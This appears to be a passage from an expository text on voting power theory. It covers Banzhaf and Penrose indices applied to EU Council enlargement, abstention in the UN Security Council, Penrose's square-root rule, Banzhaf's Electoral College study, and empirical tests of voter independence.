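Kovács and colleagues applied both indices to the possible accession of nine countries. The present rule requires the support of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the population. In addition, at least four states must oppose a proposal to block it, so 24 of the 27 can pass one whatever their population. They left out the four-state requirement because earlier work found that it affects only 19 combinations of states.

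The study uses 2023 population figures for the current members and covers enlargement in two steps. In the first, six Western Balkan countries join, making 33 members. In the second, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine also join, making 36.

| State | β, 27 members | β, 36 members | φ, 27 members | φ, 36 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.2% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| France | 10.1% | 8.3% | 13.6% | 11.8% |
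| Italy | 8.8% | 7.2% | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| Spain | 7.7% | 6.1% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Poland | 6.2% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| Ukraine | – | 5.4% | – | 6.8% |

Ukraine would rank fifth on both indices, just ahead of Poland. That result depends on a population of nearly 41 million, a 2022 figure that the war has made unreliable.

The first step, admitting the six Balkan countries, would raise the smallest members' shares of power, even though the newcomers would take 12% of the total β. The six countries would add only 3.9% to the Union's population, but they would raise the number of states needed to pass a proposal from 15 to 19. This would give more weight to the requirement that counts states, under which Malta and Germany count equally. Montenegro, with about the same population as Malta, would have a β of 1.80% in a Union of 33, while Malta has 1.74% now. In a Union of 36, every current member's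 share would fall.

Kovács and colleagues conclude that the smallest states would be the winners of the first step and may have an interest in supporting it. But β and φ are shares, and a state's share can rise even when its ψ falls, as Ireland's β did in 1986. The study does not report ψ, so we cannot tell from its figures whether Malta would be decisive more often or would only lose less than other states.

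The study also treats some groups of countries as single members, dropping the assumption that they vote independently. When France and Germany vote independently, their β values add up to 22.3% and their φ values to 31.7%. If they always voted together, their β would be 18.4% and their φ 41.1%. Their ψ would equal the sum of their separate values, as it does whenever two members merge. If the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia always voted together, their bloc would be the strongest member by β, but Germany would be the strongest by φ. This bloc is hypothetical, since the four have disagreed over the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

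### Dropping the assumption

Using other probabilities does not require a new idea of power. Leech told Albert that the voting power approach is much more general than he had portrayed it. For any pattern of voting, voter i's chance of being decisive is

Σ P(S) × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where P(S) is the probability that the other members who vote yes are exactly the set S. If every P(S) is 1/2^(n−1), the result is ψ. Under the rule [3; 2, 1, 1], other patterns give the following chances:

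| How the members vote | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All toss coins separately | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B and C always agree | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B and C always disagree | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A and B always agree | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Each votes yes 90% of the time, separately | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the first four rows, every member votes yes half the time, and only the relations between their votes change. C's chance is a quarter in one row and zero in another, so it can't be calculated just from how often each member votes yes. For a council of 27, a full description would need a probability for each of the more than 134 million possible divisions. No voting record is long enough to estimate them all from, so researchers have to assume a simpler pattern.

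One such pattern is voting in fixed alliances, for which Owen published a version of the Banzhaf measure in 1982. When a voter's power is measured, the members of that voter's alliance toss separate coins, while each of the other alliances votes as a bloc, decided by one coin toss. The second row of the table shows the results under [3; 2, 1, 1] if B and C are allies. The alliance reduces A's power by a third but does not increase B's or C's.

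Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt started instead from what members want. In their 1999 model, each member has a favourite policy and votes for a proposal if it is closer to that policy than the status quo is. A member has power if outcomes are, on average, closer to the member's favourite than to a dummy's. The measure is the dummy's average distance minus the member's, divided by the dummy's. Machover, in *Response to Schmidtchen*, welcomed the way the model keeps the voting rule separate from information about preferences.

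Felsenthal and Machover worked out what this measure becomes when the preferences carry no information. They assumed that all favourites, proposals and status quos come independently from a perfectly symmetrical space, such as a circle. Let r be the average distance from a member's favourite to the closer of the two options, and R the average distance to the farther one. By Penrose's identity, the member gets the closer option with probability (1 + ψ)/2, so the average distance to the outcome is

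(1 + ψ)/2 × r + (1 − ψ)/2 × R.

For a dummy it is (r + R)/2. The measure is therefore ψ × (R − r)/(R + r), where the factor (R − r)/(R + r) is the same for every member. Felsenthal and Machover think this vindicates ψ. The result shows that a measure designed to take account of preferences has ψ as a special case. But the symmetry makes each member equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, so the result cannot justify that assumption.

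In *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, Pitz and Ferraz (2026) give each possible coalition a level of cohesion, meaning how readily its members would work together. To calculate a voter's power, they make the probability of each set S of partners proportional to the cohesion of S with the voter added, raised to a chosen exponent b. If every coalition is equally cohesive, the result is ψ. Another version of the model is based on φ. They proved that their axioms lead to these formulas and checked the proofs by computer.

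Suppose A and B refuse to work with C under [3; 2, 1, 1]. Every coalition that includes C and another voter then has a cohesion of 0, and all other coalitions have a cohesion of 1. A is equally likely to be alone or with B, and has a swing only with B. The same is true of B with A, so both have a power of 1/2. C can only be alone and has no power. A has lost its advantage over B because it can no longer choose between partners.

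Pitz and Ferraz applied the φ version to the German Bundestag elected in 2025. The conservative CDU/CSU has a φ of 40%, and the far-right AfD and the Social Democrats have 23% each. Adjusting for the parties' distances on a left–right scale, with b = 1, changes these figures by less than four percentage points. Excluding the AfD from all coalitions, a political judgement that the researcher enters by hand, has a much larger effect. Even without an adjustment for ideology, it gives the CDU/CSU 52%, the Social Democrats 30% and the AfD nothing.

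These figures are easier to accept for forming a government than for voting on laws. Parties that refuse to govern together can still vote for the same bill. In the small example, A's calculation assumes that B joins in half the time, while C's assumes that A and B never join in, so the results cannot all be chances of being decisive in the same vote. Cohesion also applies only to the side that votes yes. Felsenthal and Machover criticised Garrett and Tsebelis for a similar asymmetry. It makes sense if the winners form an alliance to share a prize, but not if the aim is to measure influence.

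### Members who abstain

Even the most general model of yes and no votes leaves out abstention. In some bodies this makes no difference. In the Council of the European Union, an abstention has the same effect as a no under qualified majority and as a yes under unanimity. In the UN Security Council, it can have either effect, depending on how the others vote.

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires the nine votes for a substantive resolution to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this makes an abstention by any of the five a veto. But *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2014) reports that the Council has not treated it as one since 1946. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on the Council's procedure, describes a meeting on 1 August 1947 at which Britain abstained on Indonesia and asked the Council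 not to count this as a veto. The president replied that "an abstention is not considered a veto".

Writers on voting power nevertheless kept describing the rule as if abstaining meant voting no. Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and reality*, suggested that these writers overlooked abstention in real rules because their model had no place for it. Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *Misreporting rules*, tested this explanation on introductory politics textbooks, whose writers were not using the model. They found the same mistake widespread there, which left that explanation in doubt. They also ruled out the explanation that abstention is too rare or unimportant to notice.

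The mistake changes the figures greatly. Felsenthal and Machover recalculated ψ by giving each permanent member three equally likely options. The ten other members still have two, because their abstentions count as no votes. The middle column below shows the results of the same method with a lower abstention rate.

| How often each permanent member abstains | Never | 10% of the time | One third of the time |
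|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a resolution passes | 2.6% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| ψ of a permanent member | 5.2% | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| ψ of another member | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Ratio | 10.1 | 5.8 | 3.2 |

The first column gives the same values as the yes-or-no model. Abstentions help the ten non-permanent members most, because a resolution needs more of their votes when some permanent members abstain.

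Felsenthal and Machover give β values of 10.4% for a permanent member and 4.8% for a non-permanent one, a ratio of only 2.2. They obtained these by comparing the raw numbers of swings, 6,476 and 3,003. But these swings are counted out of different totals, because the other fourteen members can vote in 82,944 ways when the member left out is permanent and in 124,416 ways when it is not. Dividing each member's ψ by the sum of all fifteen gives 12.4% and 3.8%.

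The rate of abstention matters a great deal, but the voting rule does not determine it. In *Response to Braham and Steffen*, Machover admits that setting the probability of abstaining at one third lacks a solid conceptual justification and seems unrealistically high. Treating yes and no as equally likely is easier to defend because they are opposites, but abstention is not the opposite of either. Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen proposed a different model, in which members first decide whether to take part and then how to vote. Machover thinks this model is equally legitimate, but it does not determine the rate of abstention either. The only probability of taking part that is not arbitrary is one half, which would mean even more abstention.

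## Citizens who vote through representatives: the square-root rule

Malta's minister in the Council of the European Union represents about half a million people, and Germany's represents more than 80 million. Penrose proposed the square-root rule for deciding how many votes each should have. To give every citizen the same power over the final decision, a representative's power should be proportional to the square root of the number of people represented. The rule depends on the equal-likelihood assumption, which matters far more among millions of citizens than in a small council.

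In Penrose's model, the citizens of each constituency vote yes or no, and their representative then casts the constituency's whole vote in the council for the side that won a simple majority. A citizen's vote changes the final decision only if it decides the constituency's result and the representative's vote decides the council's.

### The chance of a tie

Suppose a constituency has N citizens, where N is odd, and call the number of other citizens 2j. A citizen is decisive only when the others split evenly, j against j. If they all toss fair coins, the probability of an even split is

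(2j)! ÷ (j! × j! × 2^(2j)).

The factorials count the ways to choose which j people vote yes, and 2^(2j) is the number of ways all the others can vote. For large numbers, Stirling's formula gives m! ≈ √(2πm) × (m/e)^m. Substituting it for each factorial cancels almost everything and leaves 1/√(πj). Since j is about N/2, the chance of a tie is about

√(2 ÷ (πN)).

The approximation is good even for small groups. With nine voters it gives 26.6%, and the exact figure is 27.3%.

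If all divisions are equally likely, the tie at home and the representative's swing in the council are independent, so their probabilities multiply. A citizen's power is therefore √(2/(πN)) times the representative's ψ. For every citizen to have the same power, ψ must be proportional to √N.

| | Constituency of 1 million | Constituency of 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a citizen decides the constituency's result | 1 in 1,253 | 1 in 2,507 |
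| Representative's ψ, for example | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Citizen's power over the council's decision | 1 in 6,270 | 1 in 6,270 |

For citizens of two constituencies to have equal power, the one with four times as many people needs a representative with twice the power. If its representative had four times the power, its citizens would each have twice as much power as those in the smaller constituency. By the same reasoning, Penrose thought that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million.

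The rule also follows from a different aim, which is to make the council's vote resemble a referendum of all the citizens. A representative who votes yes speaks for the yes voters at home but against the no voters, so what counts is the margin between them. If everyone tosses a coin, the average margin is √(2N/π), or about 800 people in a constituency of 1 million and 1,600 in one of 4 million. Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, proved that weights equal to these average margins bring the council's vote as close as possible to the popular vote, provided that opinions in one constituency are independent of those in another. (The measure of closeness is the average squared difference between the two margins.)

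### When weights approximate power

The square-root rule concerns each representative's ψ, but a treaty normally specifies weights. Penrose's limit theorem, as it is now called, connects the two. He claimed that the ratio of two voters' powers approaches the ratio of their weights as the voting body grows, assuming a quota of half the total weight and no voter with more than a negligible share.

Penrose based this on an approximation for the power of voter i:

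ψ_i ≈ w_i × √(2 ÷ (π × Σw²)),

where Σw² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. If the other voters toss coins, the total weight they cast for yes roughly follows a bell curve. Voter i has a swing when that total falls within a range of width w_i around the centre. The curve is almost flat there, so a voter with twice the weight has a range twice as wide and is twice as likely to be decisive. If all N voters have a weight of 1, the formula gives √(2/(πN)), the chance of a tie found above.

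Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, gave an example showing that the theorem does not always hold under the conditions Penrose stated. In a council that decides by simple majority, one member has one vote and n others have two votes each. If n is odd, the member with one vote is a dummy. If n is even, that member is as powerful as any of the others. As n increases, the ratio of that member's power to another member's alternates between 0 and 1, so it never approaches one half, the ratio of their votes.

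Their proof assumes a fixed set of whole-number weights. It excludes such cases by requiring that the weights that keep recurring as the council grows have no common divisor greater than 1. In the example, only the weight 2 recurs. Lindner and Machover think exceptions are rare and conjecture that the theorem holds with probability 1 for weights chosen at random. In real councils, voting power is often nearly proportional to weight. Under the Treaty of Nice's rule for 27 members, each state's β was within 10% of its share of the weight.

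Some exceptions don't depend on common divisors. Kurz (2018), in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*, considered a council where half the members have two votes and half have one. As the council grows, the ratio of a two-vote member's ψ to a one-vote member's approaches 2 if the quota is one half, but not if it is fixed at any other fraction. At two-thirds the ratio approaches about 1.92, a small error.

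The error can be much larger when the gap between the heaviest and lightest members keeps widening. In another of Kurz's examples, the quota is one half, the large members together hold about two-thirds of the votes, and the small members hold the rest. As each member's share shrinks towards zero, the ratio of a large member's power to a small member's grows exponentially faster than the ratio of their weights.

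### Banzhaf and the Electoral College

Banzhaf found the square-root relation independently and applied it to the US Electoral College in 1968. Each state has as many electoral votes as members of Congress, and at the time every state gave them all to the candidate who won its popular vote. The system therefore had the two stages of Penrose's model.

In the first step of the study, a computer worked out each state's power in the Electoral College. In the second, Banzhaf took a resident's chance of deciding the state's result to be inversely proportional to the square root of its population in the 1960 census. Multiplying the two gave the resident's power over the presidential election. These are some of the results, with the lowest value set to 1:

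| | Population, 1960 | Electoral votes | Power of one citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 16,782,304 | 43 | 3.312 |
| California | 15,717,204 | 40 | 3.162 |
| Alaska | 226,167 | 3 | 1.838 |
| Maine | 969,265 | 4 | 1.186 |
| District of Columbia | 763,956 | 3 | 1 |

The 3.312 in the study's title is the ratio of a New York citizen's voting power to that of a District of Columbia citizen. New York had 22 times the District's population, so a New Yorker's chance of deciding the local result was 4.7 times smaller. But New York had about 15.5 times the District's power in the Electoral College, which more than made up for this.

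The contrast was smaller between states than the comparison with the District suggests. The Constitution allows the District no more electoral votes than the least populous state, though in 1960 it had more people than six of the states with four votes. Among the states, Maine's citizens had the least power, and New Yorkers had 2.8 times as much.

Banzhaf concluded that the large states gained most from the system, because the advantage of casting all their votes as a bloc outweighed the two votes that every state gets for its senators, however few people live there. Many people had assumed that those two votes made the system favour small states. Citizens of 32 states and the District had less than average power. Two reforms then before Congress would have reversed the bias. If each state had divided its electoral votes in proportion to its popular vote, an Alaskan would have had 5.2 times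 the power of a Californian. If each congressional district had chosen one elector and each state two more, an Alaskan would have had 3.1 times the power of a New Yorker. Only a direct national election would have given all citizens equal power.

To support this result, Banzhaf pointed out that parties tended to choose candidates from large states and concentrate their campaigns there. Birch Bayh, an Indiana senator who supported direct election, welcomed the analysis but thought it left out politics. Bayh (1968) noted in *Comment* that candidates pursue swing voters in large states that either party might win, and that a large state that always votes for the same party gets as little attention as a small one.

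The political scientist Robert Sickels argued in *The Power Index and the Electoral College* (1968) that Banzhaf had counted the effect of bloc voting twice, by finding an advantage for large states in each step and multiplying the two. This is a misreading. The first step favours New York by a factor of 15.5, but the second counts against New Yorkers by a factor of 4.7, so Banzhaf divided the first number by the second.

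Sickels also complained that the second step considers only ties and ignores every election with a wider margin. That is correct if power means the ability to change the result, since a single vote can do so only in a tie. But the whole comparison then depends on how often large and small states come close to a tie. Sickels thought no available evidence could prove or disprove any such measure for the Electoral College.

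Miller repeated the calculation in *A Priori Voting Power When One Vote Counts in Two Ways*, using the electoral votes assigned after the 2000 census. Californians then had about 3.5 times the power of voters in Montana, who had the least. A direct national election would have given every voter more power than the Electoral College gave voters in any state except California.

The same thing happens in one of Miller's small examples, which has nine voters in three equal districts. Each voter has a 1/2 chance of deciding their district, and the district has a 1/2 chance of deciding the result, so a voter's power is 25%. If all nine vote together by simple majority, it is 27%. No voting rule gives voters more power on average than a direct majority vote.

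The same fact exposed an error in Banzhaf's figures for the district plan. He had calculated a voter's power through the district and through the state separately, then added the two, as if people cast a separate vote at each level. This makes average power higher than under direct election, which is impossible. Miller found that the method still gets the ratios of voters' power between states roughly right.

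### A square-root proposal for Europe

European governments came closest to using Penrose's rule when they renegotiated the Council's voting system. In 2004 Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, proposed giving each state a weight proportional to the square root of its population. They chose a quota that made each state's β almost exactly equal to its share of the weight.

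The quota matters because 27 members are too few for the limit theorem to guarantee that power follows weight. With a quota of one half, the largest states would have slightly more than their share of power. With unanimity, all states would be equally powerful. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, put the best quota in between at 62% for 25 members and 61.5% for 27. For an average union of M states it is about

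1/2 + 1/√(πM),

which gives 61% for 27 members and falls towards one half as the union grows. (The exact figure depends on the states' populations, and *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* gives 61.4% for 27.)

The media called the plan the Jagiellonian Compromise because it gave the largest states more power than the Treaty of Nice did but less than the voting system that later replaced Nice's. Under Nice, Germany had 29 votes and Malta 3, a ratio of about ten to one. Germany had about 205 times Malta's population, so the square-root rule would have given it about 14 times Malta's weight. The original proposal, *Voting in the European Union*, presented the plan as a way to meet some of Germany's demands while keeping Spain and Poland among the Union's large countries, though with much less power than under Nice.

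About 50 scientists supported the plan in a 2004 open letter to the governments, according to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008), and Poland argued for square-root weights at a summit in June 2007. The governments instead adopted a double majority of states and population in the Treaty of Lisbon that December, and have used it since 2014.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński object that the double majority helps the largest states through the population requirement and the smallest through the count of states, but disadvantages medium-sized ones. They point out that Penrose warned in 1952 that such a combination would favour large countries.

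They also give an example in which the governments of Malta and Italy vote yes and Spain's votes no. Italians favor the proposal by 30 million to 29 million, while all 43 million Spaniards oppose it. The countries voting yes have more than 59 million people, but only about 30 million of them agree with the vote.

The example shows how representation can hide a minority, but it is a weak argument for square roots. Under the square-root rule, Italy's weight would be about 7.7, Malta's 0.6 and Spain's 6.6, so the yes side would still be ahead. Fixed weights can't reflect how divided each country is on a particular proposal, so the case for square roots has to depend on how close the votes within countries usually are.

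### Are large electorates more evenly divided?

If a million people vote by tossing coins, the average margin is 800 votes, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. With four million voters, the average margin is half that percentage. The square-root rule therefore implies that elections are extremely close, and closer in large electorates than in small ones.

Suppose instead that the yes vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 49% and 51%, whatever the size of the constituency. With 1 million citizens, that range contains about 20,000 possible totals, so a citizen has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being decisive. With 4 million, the chance is about 1 in 80,000. The chance is proportional to 1/N rather than 1/√N, so for citizens to have equal power, the larger constituency's representative needs four times the ψ of the smaller one's. More generally, if the typical percentage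 margin does not depend on the size of the electorate, representatives' power should be proportional to population.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested these possibilities against real elections. They used votes for president in each US state from 1960 to 2000, elections to state legislatures, the US House and the US Senate, and national elections in Europe between 1950 and 1998. Outside the presidential data, they excluded contests where the loser got less than 10% of the vote. For each set of elections, they fitted a curve in which the percentage margin is proportional to a power of the number of voters. An exponent of −0.5 would support the square-root rule, and an exponent of 0 would mean that the margin does not depend on the number of voters.

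Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) reported in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* that the typical percentage margin varied with the number of voters raised to the power −0.16 for presidential votes, and roughly −0.1 overall. If voters were independent, the exponent would be −0.5. In 2000 California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont, so its percentage margin should typically be about a sixth of Vermont's under independence, but more than half with an exponent of −0.16.

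They traced the difference to swings of opinion that move many voters at once. To test this, they took the presidential votes in each congressional district, removed the national swing and assigned the districts to states at random. Votes in the large simulated states were much closer than in the small ones, with an exponent of −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that the square-root rule predicts. Real states lack this pattern because neighbouring districts tend to move together, and so does the whole country.

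Gelman and colleagues also used an election-forecasting model to estimate a voter's chance of being decisive in the presidential elections from 1952 to 1992, leaving out 1968. That chance varied little with state size, though it was slightly higher in the smallest states because every state has at least three electoral votes. This contradicts Banzhaf's conclusion that large states gain, if power means a realistic chance of being decisive. The forecasts also account for the fact that the two stages are not independent. When a national election is close enough for Utah's electoral votes to matter, Utah is almost certain to vote Republican, so its voters are very unlikely to be decisive.

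An exponent of −0.1 for margins means that a citizen's chance of being decisive is proportional to 1/N^0.9. A representative's fair voting power would then be proportional to the constituency's population raised to the exponent 0.9, so a constituency of 4 million would need about 3.5 times the voting power of one with 1 million. Gelman and colleagues hesitated to recommend such an awkward rule and concluded that weights proportional to population are basically fair.

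This is strong evidence about the Electoral College, where citizens vote in the first stage. It is less direct evidence about the Council of the European Union, because people do not vote on each proposal before their minister does. But there is little reason to expect opinions on those proposals to be more evenly divided than votes in elections. Parties competing for votes try to appeal to the middle, which should keep elections close, whereas a proposal on fishing quotas may have the support of nearly everyone in one country and hardly anyone in another.

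### Opinions shared within constituencies

Kirsch worked out the fair weights under two models of how citizens influence one another or share opinions. In both, the fair weight is the average margin between yes and no voters, as it is for independent voters.

The first is a general form of Straffin's model, in which voters share an unknown probability of voting yes. A collective bias, perhaps from a common religion or economic interest, raises or lowers that probability for each proposal. If the bias follows the same pattern in every constituency, fair weights are proportional to population once constituencies are large, even if the bias is weak. When the common probability is equally likely to take any value between 49% and 51%, the average margin is about 10,000 votes in a constituency of 1 million and 40,000 in one of 4 million. Coin tossing would produce average margins of about 800 and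 1,600.

Kirsch also allowed the bias to be weaker in larger countries, which may be more diverse. If the bias shrinks in proportion to N^(−a), with a below one half, fair weights are proportional to N^(1−a). Setting a to 0.1 reproduces the 0.9th-power rule. The square-root rule applies only when the bias shrinks faster than 1/√N, so that random differences between individuals outweigh it.

In the second model, which comes from the physics of magnets, each citizen tends to agree with the average of all the others, and J is the strength of this tendency. When J is below 1, fair weights are still proportional to √N, but multiplied by 1/√(1 − J). A constituency where J is 0.75 should therefore have twice the weight of an equally large one whose citizens vote independently. When J is above 1, agreement reinforces itself until most people are on the same side, and fair weights become proportional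 to population. At J = 1.1, the average margin is already about half the electorate, as in a vote of 75% to 25%.

The square-root rule can therefore hold even when citizens' votes are somewhat dependent on one another, as long as the dependence largely cancels out over a large population, but a swing that affects everyone does not cancel out.

*Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021) extended the second model so that citizens also tend to agree with people in other constituencies. When this tendency is weak and equally strong everywhere, the fair weight is a constant amount for every constituency plus an amount proportional to √N. The constant helps small constituencies, so correlations do not always shift weight towards the large ones. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) addresses how to estimate the strength of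 such tendencies, which a union could then use to set its weights.

All of these models allow only yes and no votes. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2017), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, instead model a council that chooses a point on a scale. Each representative supports the position of their constituency's median citizen, and the council adopts the position of its weighted median member. A citizen's power is the chance that their preferred position becomes the council's decision.

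If all citizens' preferences come independently from the same distribution, weights should again be proportional to √N in a council with many members, but for a different reason. A citizen in a constituency of 4 million is a quarter as likely to be the constituency's median voter as one in a constituency of 1 million. But the median of a larger group varies less, so the larger constituency's representative is more often near the centre of the council. With the same weight, that representative is about twice as likely to be the council's median. Doubling the representative's weight makes up the remaining factor of two.

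Kurz and colleagues call this result fragile. If preferences also differ between constituencies, each median depends mainly on local conditions rather than on the number of citizens. Large constituencies then lose the advantage of being near the centre, and fair weights move closer to being proportional to population. An earlier version, *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012), suggested that square roots might suit policies such as competition law, where differences between countries may be small or unstable, and that weights proportional to population might suit agriculture or fisheries, since some members are islands and others have no coast.

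Economists who judge voting rules by how well off they make people have found a similar pattern. In Barberà and Jackson's model (*On the Weights of Nations*, 2006), the best rule gives each country a weight and keeps the status quo unless enough weighted votes favour a change. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) summarises such results as showing that square-root weights maximise welfare when citizens' preferences are independent, and proportional weights do so when everyone in a constituency agrees.

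### What the a priori defence concedes

Supporters of the square-root rule can reply that it concerns a priori power and was never meant to predict elections. Gelman and colleagues agree that a constitution should not give a state extra votes because its elections happen to be one-sided. They note that nobody proposes compensating Utah and Massachusetts for being far from the national median.

But leaving out such details does not require assuming that citizens vote independently. Leech defended ψ by saying that it counts every combination of votes because each voter has the right to choose how to vote. Gelman and colleagues answer that treating all voters equally is not the same as treating all combinations equally. A model in which opinions are equally correlated within every constituency also treats all citizens alike and refers to no particular country or party. Depending on the form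 of the correlation, a citizen's chance of being decisive can then fall in proportion to 1/√N, 1/N or anything in between, so requiring an a priori rule is not enough to choose among these possibilities.

The square-root rule also has a practical defence. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that citizens' votes are correlated, but doubt anyone could design a rival system around correlations that vary from issue to issue and change over time. Kirsch prefers square roots for constitutions for similar reasons, and adds that churches, parties and unions are losing influence in Western countries, so citizens may become more independent.

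Shared opinion would have to decline extremely far for the square-root rule to hold. In a constituency of 1 million independent voters, the result typically deviates from 50% by only about 0.05 percentage points. If common swings fell from five points to one, they would still be much larger than that, and fair weights would still be close to proportional. Kirsch also thinks it more important to protect small countries from domination by large ones than the reverse. That is a reasonable political aim and a reason to favour small countries, but it doesn't show that square-root weights make citizens equal.

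Anyone who defends the rule on a priori grounds therefore concedes that it equalises power only among imagined citizens whose opinions are independent. Suppose the representatives of the two constituencies in the first example have ψ of 0.2 and 0.4, as the rule requires, but support for each proposal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 49% and 51%, independently in each constituency. The representatives' chances of being decisive in the council stay the same, provided the other constituencies' votes are still independent and equally likely to be yes or no. But a citizen of the smaller constituency now has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, while a citizen of the larger one has a 1 in 200,000 chance.
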